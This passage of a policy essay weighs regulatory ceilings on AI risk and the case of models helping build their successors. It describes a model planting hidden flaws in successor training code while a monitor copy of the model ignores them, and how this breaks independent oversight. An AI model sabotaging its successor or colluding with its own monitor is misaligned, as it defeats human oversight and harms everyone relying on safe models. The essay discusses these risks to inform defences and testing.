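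The hardest case is when models already available have taken the total risk above the ceiling. A new model might then add almost no risk, because attackers already have an equivalent. HSE has faced a similar problem with asbestos. A ban does not fully solve the problem when a hazard is already widespread, so HSE also requires remedial work, such as removing asbestos before anyone demolishes a building. For AI, this would mean spending more on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not anyone blocks the next release.

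But this doesn't settle whether to block the release. Someone who cares only about consequences would allow it if it really added no risk and brought some benefit. Someone worried about drift would refuse, because every developer can make the same argument, and because a ceiling that stops applying once the world has exceeded it gives careless companies a reason to exceed it. I expect a regulator's answer to depend on how sure it is that attackers could easily switch to the existing model. If the regulator is unsure, it has a strong reason to refuse, because the release can't be undone.

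### The use of a model to build its successor

When a model helps design, train and test the next one, there is no older practice without AI to compare this work with. The best available comparison is a slower version of the same work, in which people review more of what the model does.

No existing rule sets a numerical ceiling for this case, and the law may not fully cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows EU and Californian rules, mainly covers models it has released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

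When a model helps build its successor, the checks on its work are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose the model puts hidden flaws into the successor's training code, and a human reviewer and an AI monitor would each catch 90% of them. If the two checks fail independently, 1% of the flaws get through, but this rises to 10% if the monitor is a copy of the model and ignores the flaws that model inserted. Such flaws are also hard to reverse, because although a company can stop using a model within minutes, it may have to go back several generations if a flaw has passed into a successor that then helped build another.

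Amodei's waiting period would give people time to look for such flaws. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle three to four times as long. Even if building took no time, there could be at most about four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, as Amodei intends.

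The wait limits how often a company can take a step, but not how large each step is. It would also apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might avoid it with a series of small upgrades unless the law measured total improvement since the last wait. And the wait is useful only if evaluators can find problems in that time. METR had extensive private data and still couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

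On the five tests, this case calls for more precaution than the other two, but people who accept that can still disagree about the remedy. Those who expect less careful rivals to continue anyway may think that one country can usefully demand no more than a mandatory wait that a regulator can extend. Others, who doubt that evaluators could recognise a dangerous successor, would forbid this use of AI until someone shows that evaluators can. Part of that disagreement can be tested. Developers could plant known flaws in a successor's training code without telling the reviewers, then count how many the reviewers find before the waiting period ends.
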